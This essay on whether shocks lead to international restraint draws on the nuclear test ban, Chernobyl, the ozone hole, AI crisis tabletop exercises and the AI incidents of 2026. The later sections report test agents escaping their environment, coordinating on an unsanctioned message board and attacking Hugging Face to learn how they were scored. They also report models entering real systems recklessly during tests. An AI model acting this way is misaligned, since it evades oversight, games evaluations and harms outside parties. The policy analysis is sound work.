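The test ban took much longer, and an earlier shock had started the effort. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll in the Pacific with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Talks on ending nuclear tests began the following year and repeatedly stalled over underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. In 1958, experts from both blocs estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, but only 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some doubtful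 cases.

The missile crisis briefly seemed to have solved this problem. In December 1962, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote that he would accept two or three inspections a year. President Kennedy replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had already come down from 12–20 inspections to 8–10. He also corrected Khrushchev's belief that an American negotiator had offered two to four. Burr and Montford (2003) report in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Kennedy was later willing to consider six or even five.

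The two leaders were therefore perhaps two inspections a year apart, but they never agreed on a number. By July 1963, Khrushchev would not allow any. He called inspection a cover for spying, and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A government can intend to keep an agreement and still refuse inspection because it doesn't want its rival to know how far behind it is. China might have the same reason to keep foreigners out of its data centres.

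The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The final negotiation took ten days, after eight years of effort, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

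The missile crisis was only part of the reason for the limited test ban. Khrushchev had rejected much the same ban in 1961, and the crisis made both sides keener to reach an agreement. But Burr and Montford also describe public alarm over fallout, Moscow's quarrel with China, and Kennedy's conciliatory speech of June 1963. If a similar crisis had happened in 1955, negotiators would have had no agreed science of detection and no draft treaty to fall back on.

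The treaty did restrain both superpowers, which stopped testing in the atmosphere. But they went on testing underground for three more decades, and in the United States this was a condition of military support. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* lists the four "Safeguards" that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, demanded in return for their backing:

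- an aggressive programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could keep their scientists
- the ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

Kennedy accepted these terms, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Safeguards show how a government can sign an agreement it doesn't fully trust. Better monitoring addressed the fear of secret cheating, and readiness to resume testing addressed the fear that the treaty would collapse. But the first Safeguard largely cancelled the treaty's effect on the arms race. In 1971, a Pentagon official credited underground tests with making new American missiles far more effective.

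The partial ban may also have delayed a full one. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, argue that the treaty reduced public pressure for further limits by ending the most visible and frightening tests. An AI agreement that covered only the largest training runs, because those are the easiest to see, could likewise lead developers to put more effort into whatever it left out and voters to think the problem was solved.

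The superpowers did not fully comply with the treaty, which also forbids underground explosions that send radioactive debris across a border. Some of their tests leaked, and a State Department document published by the National Security Archive describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement" between them to keep such incidents quiet. Both evidently preferred to tolerate small violations rather than risk a public quarrel that might end the treaty. France and China never signed it, and France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

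### Chernobyl and two other reactor accidents

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden noticed unusually high radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and later resettled another 210,000.

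In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a state to promptly tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other sets out how states can ask for and provide help. Neither limits how many reactors a country may build or sets rules for their design, and states may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. States did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and sets no penalties.

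Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the first two conventions to the danger to people in many countries and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which gave governments somewhere to negotiate. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by the West. The IAEA also had its own lawyers and engineers, and it had published voluntary guidelines on warning and assistance before the accident. The obligations were also light. A state that promises to report accidents doesn't have to do anything until one happens, and as Forsmark had shown, its neighbours may find out anyway.

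The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States helps isolate the effect of harm that crosses borders. The IAEA already existed then too, and the accident caused great alarm, with around 140,000 people leaving their homes. But very little radiation escaped, and none harmed another country. The United States reformed its own regulation, and American power companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. The IAEA offered safety reviews to countries that asked for them. No treaty followed, although nuclear operators around the world copied the American institute after Chernobyl.

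The 2011 tsunami disaster at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but it led only to a non-binding international action plan. Most of the fallout landed in the Pacific, which again suggests that cross-border harm matters. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 1986 conventions already covered warning and assistance, leaving governments less to agree on.

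### The ozone hole

The discovery of the ozone hole is the best example of a shock that led to lasting restraint. In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to cut CFC production by half in stages. Later amendments turned the cuts into a near-complete phase-out, and the world has now eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances.

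This agreement limited the dangerous product itself. The UN's environment programme had spent years preparing for it, and a small number of companies made most of the gas, so governments could monitor production. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Above all, the largest producer, DuPont, expected to make money from replacements that would let people keep using refrigerators, and it dropped its opposition to international limits.

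There is no obvious substitute for the AI systems that a pause would delay. A government that wants a more capable system than its rival's would not accept existing models or narrow tools instead.

### The anthrax letters

A week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations, and later to two senators. The letters killed five people and infected seventeen others.

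Only two months earlier, the United States had rejected a plan to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids countries to develop or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union had secretly violated it for years. Negotiators had worked since 1995 on a protocol under which governments would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and permit investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, American officials said the protocol would not reliably catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. They had some grounds for the first objection, since a factory can use much the same equipment to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon.

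The letters did not change their minds. At a review conference that autumn, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. When governments met again a year later, they agreed only to hold annual discussions.

American civilian spending on biodefence, by contrast, rose almost at once, from roughly $600 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $4 billion in fiscal year 2002. The government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for other vaccines and drugs. Congress also tightened the rules on who could possess dangerous microbes. Some of this would have happened after September 11 even without the anthrax letters.

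The protocol probably wouldn't have prevented the attack, which makes this a weaker example than it first seems of a government doubting verification and investing in countermeasures instead. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an American army laboratory. He died before trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a treaty aimed at secret state programmes had little chance of stopping one man with lawful access to anthrax. Vaccines and stricter laboratory rules suited the threat better, regardless of what anyone thought about inspection.

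The FBI's conclusion also suggests that countermeasures can increase the risk of an insider attack. The new money paid for more laboratories and gave more people access to dangerous microbes, so it enlarged the kind of workforce the attack had apparently come from. Giving many more people access to powerful hacking models so they can defend networks carries a similar risk.

### Conditions for an agreement

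One explanation for these different outcomes is that a shock leads to an international agreement when five conditions already hold: there is a capable institution that the main states accept, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the states' interests are compatible, and a solution is ready to use.

Chernobyl fits this explanation well. The anthrax case also fits, as an example of failure, because investigators took years to name a culprit, the harm was almost entirely American, and the convention had no agency of its own. COVID-19 suggests that institutions and cross-border harm are not enough. The World Health Organization already existed and the whole world suffered, but governments argued over the origin of the virus and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no direct means of enforcement, and the United States has not joined it.

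The Cuban missile crisis fits less well, because three governments, two of them bitter rivals, drafted the test ban themselves in Moscow, rather than leaving it to an international agency with technical authority over nuclear weapons. A strong institution may matter a great deal when dozens of countries must agree, but much less when only two or three need to. That is somewhat encouraging for a bargain between the United States and China.

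The ozone case suggests that states may not need to be certain of a problem's cause before they agree to act. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had good reason to suspect CFCs, but the research flights that firmly linked them to the Antarctic ozone hole were still under way. Governments acted on strong suspicion because acting had become affordable.

Compatible interests are the hardest condition to test. Historians usually infer them from the fact that governments signed an agreement, so they cannot explain why the governments signed. To be useful for prediction, compatibility has to be judged before the negotiation ends, and in 1962 an observer could have judged it either way. Both superpowers wanted to avoid nuclear war, but each wanted better weapons than the other.

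The choice of cases also limits what they can teach. Chernobyl and the ozone hole are famous partly because treaties followed, while few people remember the scares that led to nothing. Five conditions that can each be present or absent allow 32 combinations, so a handful of cases cannot show which conditions matter, especially since several tend to occur together. Including other cases would also change the conclusions. Wilkinson and colleagues include the 2008 financial crisis, after which regulators agreed on stricter capital requirements for banks, a real limit on a profitable industry. Governments also agreed to keep military bases out of Antarctica and nuclear weapons out of orbit without waiting for a disaster, when they had little to give up in either place.

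### When shocks led to restraint

The five conditions do not determine what kind of agreement follows, even when all of them hold. Chernobyl met all five and led to duties to warn and help. Among the cases here, only the test ban and the ozone agreement placed binding international limits on a dangerous activity. Neither required a government to trust a rival with its security. Under the test ban, the superpowers could monitor each other's atmospheric tests from a distance and still improve their weapons through underground tests. Chemical companies affected by the ozone agreement could sell other products.

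Some countries also restrained themselves without a treaty. After Three Mile Island, American power companies cancelled many planned reactors. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within months and decided to close the rest. Both countries could do this because they could get electricity in other ways and giving up reactors did not make them easier to conquer. A government that stopped training frontier models while others continued would worry that it was making itself easier to conquer.

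States also usually took longer to agree on restraint. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions took months, and the United States began funding biodefence within a year. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first scientific warning, and the test ban eight years after talks began. After a shared AI scare, the United States and China could plausibly agree within a few months to warn each other about escaped systems and help trace them. They would give up little by doing so, and each could keep the promise while spending heavily on its own defences and training its next model.

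## How officials choose in simulated AI crises

No government has yet faced an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, so researchers study invented ones. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and decide how to respond to a crisis the organisers have written. By autumn 2025, RAND had held 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios, in its Infinite Potential series, according to RAND's Rich Girven. He describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, so the results are better evidence of what officials find they lack in a crisis than of what a real government would do.

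### How RAND's exercises work

RAND calls its method "Day After". Each exercise lasts two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and a RAND facilitator plays the national security adviser.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world whose politics and weaknesses are much like today's. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. They then look back at their first response, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis.

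Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts then sort it into the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had already written. For the rogue-AI scenario, Smith and colleagues report how many runs an idea came up in, but not how many players supported it.

### A cyberattack by rogue agents

RAND began its four runs of that scenario, Robot Insurgency, in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

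In the first turn, players had to choose a response before they knew who was to blame. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a runaway AI, they would want China's immediate help locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so a government that wrongly suspected China might rule out joint action within days.

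Some exercises leave out the uncertainty about who is responsible. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July event at the think tank CSIS in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure. Politicians who rehearse only crises in which China is the known attacker may be quicker to blame China in a real one.

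The Robot Insurgency players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. They chose to harden critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A pause would not qualify, because its value depends on who was to blame, and few officials would offer China a joint halt while they suspected it of killing 26 people.

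Once players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital for containing the agents. They wanted officials to set up a back channel to Beijing before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the danger. They also wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In every run, some players also wanted plans for rapidly developing AI for cyberdefence, which would speed up part of AI development instead of pausing it.

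The players' move towards cooperation depended on being told for certain, within a week, that no government was behind the attack. Real investigators might take much longer to establish this, or might never convince both governments.

Fifty people took part in the four runs, and 17 of them were current or former officials. Eleven of those officials made up one group. The other three groups were mostly analysts, and Smith and colleagues do not separate their views from the officials'. RAND invited many of the players because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it, so they probably knew more about it than a real cabinet would.

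### An engineered virus

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus that causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

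Players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. If AI mainly helps people who already have training and a laboratory, intelligence agencies can watch a fairly small number of suspects, but governments have more reason to control the models if almost anyone can use them to make a weapon, because there are then too many people to watch. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, held a similar exercise for senior international figures at the Munich Security Conference. It expects the barriers for would-be attackers to fall as AI design tools become more capable and easier to obtain.

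The players in RAND's exercises ranked better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help in either case, as the most important need. They also wanted to monitor proliferation and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence. Restricting models would have meant settling a harder argument about how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a one-paragraph summary by a third party, adds that the exercises showed that containing advanced AI capabilities is probably infeasible, and that players consistently favoured resilience. If this summary is accurate, it nearly explains why players did not rely on limits. But containing an existing capability is a different task from agreeing not to build the next one, because a thief can copy a finished model onto a few drives,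 while training a new frontier model takes thousands of chips.

### Why a pause hardly came up

Smith and colleagues record no proposal to pause AI development, by the United States alone or jointly with China, in any of the four Robot Insurgency runs. Shenk and colleagues do not list one among their main findings either. Neither team gives a reason for rejecting a pause, so any explanation has to be inferred from how the exercises worked.

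Urgency does not seem to fully explain why players favoured defences over a pause. Halting training would not have recalled agents that had already escaped or cured people who were already ill. But early warning would not have stopped the pandemic in Viral Uplift either, and players still ranked it first. They were evidently thinking about the next attack as well as the current one, and a pause might have made the next attack less likely.

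The options that players received may have mattered more. RAND's summary of Robot Insurgency mentions military action against suspected states and the shutdown of digital systems, but no limit on AI development. Players could suggest their own ideas, but with two hours to deal with a national emergency, most groups would probably start with the options they were given. Few would have time to invent a treaty and work out how to verify it.

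RAND's way of recording the discussions also tends to produce lists of things the United States could build or plan. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, uses much the same categories to report on 26 games about economic disruption. But the categories do not exclude agreements. Players in every run of Robot Insurgency asked for a playbook on international cooperation, and analysts could have recorded a proposed pause there.

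A stronger bias arises because all the players represent officials serving the same president. They can order the government to harden a power grid and assume that it will, but they cannot reach an agreement with China because nobody in the room can accept on China's behalf. They can do little more than request a back channel. These exercises would therefore favour countermeasures even if every player thought that inspectors could enforce a pause perfectly.

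RAND could test how much this matters. Its researchers already plan to rerun Robot Insurgency with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly. They could also give half the groups a draft agreement with China that includes inspection terms, and have a second team play Beijing. If those groups still chose only defences, their reasons would be much better evidence of whether officials doubt that a pause can work.

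### Weighing safety against falling behind

Players in another RAND scenario did consider an understanding with China. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs that began with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

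Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's progress. Those who gave more weight to safety were prepared to sacrifice some of America's advantage for an "entente", or friendly understanding, with China. An entente is looser than a pause but requires a similar willingness to give up a lead.

Players' choices also depended a lot on how valuable they thought it was to build AGI first. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. They took more seriously the options that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players were also unsure whether to believe the technical claims about China's timetable and the American company's system.

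This fits the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a state's choice depends on how it compares defeat with catastrophe. It also suggests that a shared incident would not make officials agree. The players heard the same briefings and still disagreed, because they differed about which danger was worse. The scenario was about Chinese progress, which probably drew attention to the danger of falling behind. An accident might have drawn more attention to safety.

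A small experiment tested whether imagining an AI crisis changes how likely people think cooperation between the United States and China is. A researcher recruited 42 people from a chat group connected to an online forum where AI risk is a regular topic. About half first read a scenario in which they were the American president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, China intended to hand its military systems over to the AI within days or weeks, and advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. After deciding whether to approve the strike, these participants estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation over the next hundred years. The others gave their estimates without reading the scenario.

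| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust joint pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored international project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates rose. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. But with roughly 21 people in each group, one or two people's answers could account for much of the change. If the figures are averages, a single person answering 90% instead of 10% would raise a group's estimate by almost four points.

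The questions are a more serious weakness. Participants predicted what governments would do at some point in a century, not what they would choose after a crisis. The scenario also concerned a rival's breakthrough rather than an accident that frightened both countries. Every question was about cooperation, so the experiment could not show whether the scenario also made war seem more likely. It may have, since 38% of those who read it authorised the strike. Even after reading the scenario, participants thought an agreement on weapons was about two and a half times as likely as a pause.

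### Negotiating during the crisis

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France faced a different kind of crisis. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, using the Day After method. Between fifteen and twenty officials in each country played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the ministers' government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer.

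In the first turn, the ministers had some power over the developer, although using it meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. The government lost its leverage because it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. A pause agreed at that point would not have recalled them either.

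Officials in all three countries concluded that they needed international cooperation but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They wanted frameworks that governments could activate quickly and agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency. Without these thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing. They also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries.

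The players in each session belonged to a single national cabinet, so this result probably reflects what officials expect of diplomacy more than any bargaining they did. Their expectation is well founded, since even the light agreements on warning and assistance after Chernobyl took five months. This expectation supports the advice from Wilkinson and colleagues to draft agreements before a crisis. But a framework that works quickly for three European allies might not work between Washington and Beijing.

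Other organisers do have participants play a rival state. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington in which some participants played China. The exercise began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Players struggled to verify the intelligence and to decide on a proportionate response. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

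The longest record of games between rival players comes from Intelligence Rising, which began in 2018. Players represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Google and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. They usually form four teams, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

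Players repeatedly made international agreements, including some to slow progress and concentrate on safety, but they struggled to trust one another and often deceived one another. In all the games, teams commonly stole one another's model weights or algorithmic secrets. When races continued, they often ended with an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Yet good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement also had to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. A pause that limited training but left one side fearing for its political survival would not meet that condition.

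This is useful evidence that real people try to make deals when the game allows it, and that suspicion then makes the deals fragile. It cannot show how often a real agreement would fail. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, whom an independent specialist questioned in a structured way, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Players also lose nothing by cheating, and some may enjoy it, whereas governments that break a treaty can lose trade, allies or a war.

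More recent games have started with a government that already wants a pause. *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, describes "Plan A", a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deter one another by being able to destroy each other's compute. One player has described two exercises related to this plan. In the first, a competent American government that was deeply worried about AI led an international pause that kept humans in control. China accepted because it would otherwise have lost the race to the United States, so almost any deal that gave it a share of the future was an improvement. China had made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

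In the second exercise, the worried government was China's, and the AI systems took over easily. China had less compute and less diplomatic influence, and it had nothing to offer an American government that didn't share its fear. Another participant thought China could have bargained more boldly. China also had little time, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

Two games are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which government the incident frightens. They provide little evidence of whether an incident would frighten the American government enough to seek a pause. In the game that ended in a successful pause, the organisers had made the president much more worried and competent than the player expected a real one to be.

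## How the United States and China responded to the AI incidents of 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were much smaller than the crises officials had rehearsed. They did little damage but alarmed many of the people who build frontier models, and by December the head of Anthropic was ready to support a pause if it was global and verifiable. The American and Chinese governments agreed to warn each other about AI incidents but did not support a pause. Washington also took more control over the release of American models, without limiting how capable the next ones could become.

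### Before the July break-in

American officials had begun to act before any agents escaped. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's Mythos model and the cyberattacks it might enable, the Miami Herald reported. In May, American and Chinese delegations discussed AI guardrails at the Beijing summit and planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent said at the time that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because of this lead.

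In June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis in October called the result a licensing system in practice. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributes both interventions to fear of cyberattacks. It reports that officials privately thought a completely hands-off policy was untenable, although the administration publicly opposed anything like "an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

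Anthropic also raised the possibility of a pause in June. It said its models were increasingly able to design their own successors, and that the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Semafor. So the American controls and the companies' calls for restraint both began before the July break-in, though the break-in intensified the calls.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

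In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

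Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' later report, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), says OpenAI paused only parts of its frontier development. The company released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, on 3 September.

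Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide their actions. Google and Meta confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

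These events had much of what makes a focusing event, since they were sudden and public and suggested that greater harm could follow. Investigators also knew whose agents were responsible, which removed the uncertainty that had divided the players in RAND's cyberattack exercise. But the events harmed only a handful of companies, and in the best-documented case an American developer's agents had attacked a platform based in New York, which Chinese officials could reasonably see as an American problem.

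### What AI companies asked for and promised

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a one-sentence letter called "Pacing the Frontier". By 30 July it had 1,293 signatures, according to Notebookcheck. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and, as Fortune (2026) reported, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

The employees asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI itself does AI research (quoted in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. It did not call for an immediate slowdown or say when one should happen, which let people who disagreed about a pause sign the same text.

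Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Two days later, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, said he was resigning because his employer and OpenAI were both racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

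Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September (Amodei 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He admitted that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody had been hurt and the damage was minimal, but he feared that a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones, whereas an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

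His plan had three steps:

- independent evaluators working inside each frontier company, with access like an employee's
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be checked

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and said some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help.

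The other leaders' responses that day were supportive but even less specific. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the "slowdown commitments" of September, then, two companies firmly promised to let outsiders watch, and four endorsed slowing down in general terms. None of the four leaders promised to train any model later or make it smaller.

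### September's diplomacy

Amodei thought American companies could slow down only by as much as they led China, because if they slowed by more, unrestrained Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore also asked Washington to preserve the lead by not selling powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and by cracking down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

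Beijing responded mainly to this request. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to compute. Beijing had a point, because from its side the plan called for China to slow down while helping the United States stay ahead.

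Amodei had described several possible agreements with China, in order of difficulty. The easiest was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that each country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War limits on missiles left each side able to deter the other.

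The two governments chose something easier than any of these. At talks in New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He said it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented the idea as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded chip export controls, the issue Beijing most wanted to reopen.

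After a three-day summit in Washington, the United States and China announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to improve crisis communications between their armed forces and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China's one-page statement gave little detail. The agreement came within three months of the break-in, faster than the eight months the United States and the Soviet Union needed to agree on a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis. Agreement was easier because the two governments had been discussing AI since May and neither had to limit its own development.

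At home, Trump kept to voluntary measures. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

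Before the midterm elections, some members of Congress pressed House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine.

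### From "joint guardrails" to a conditional pause

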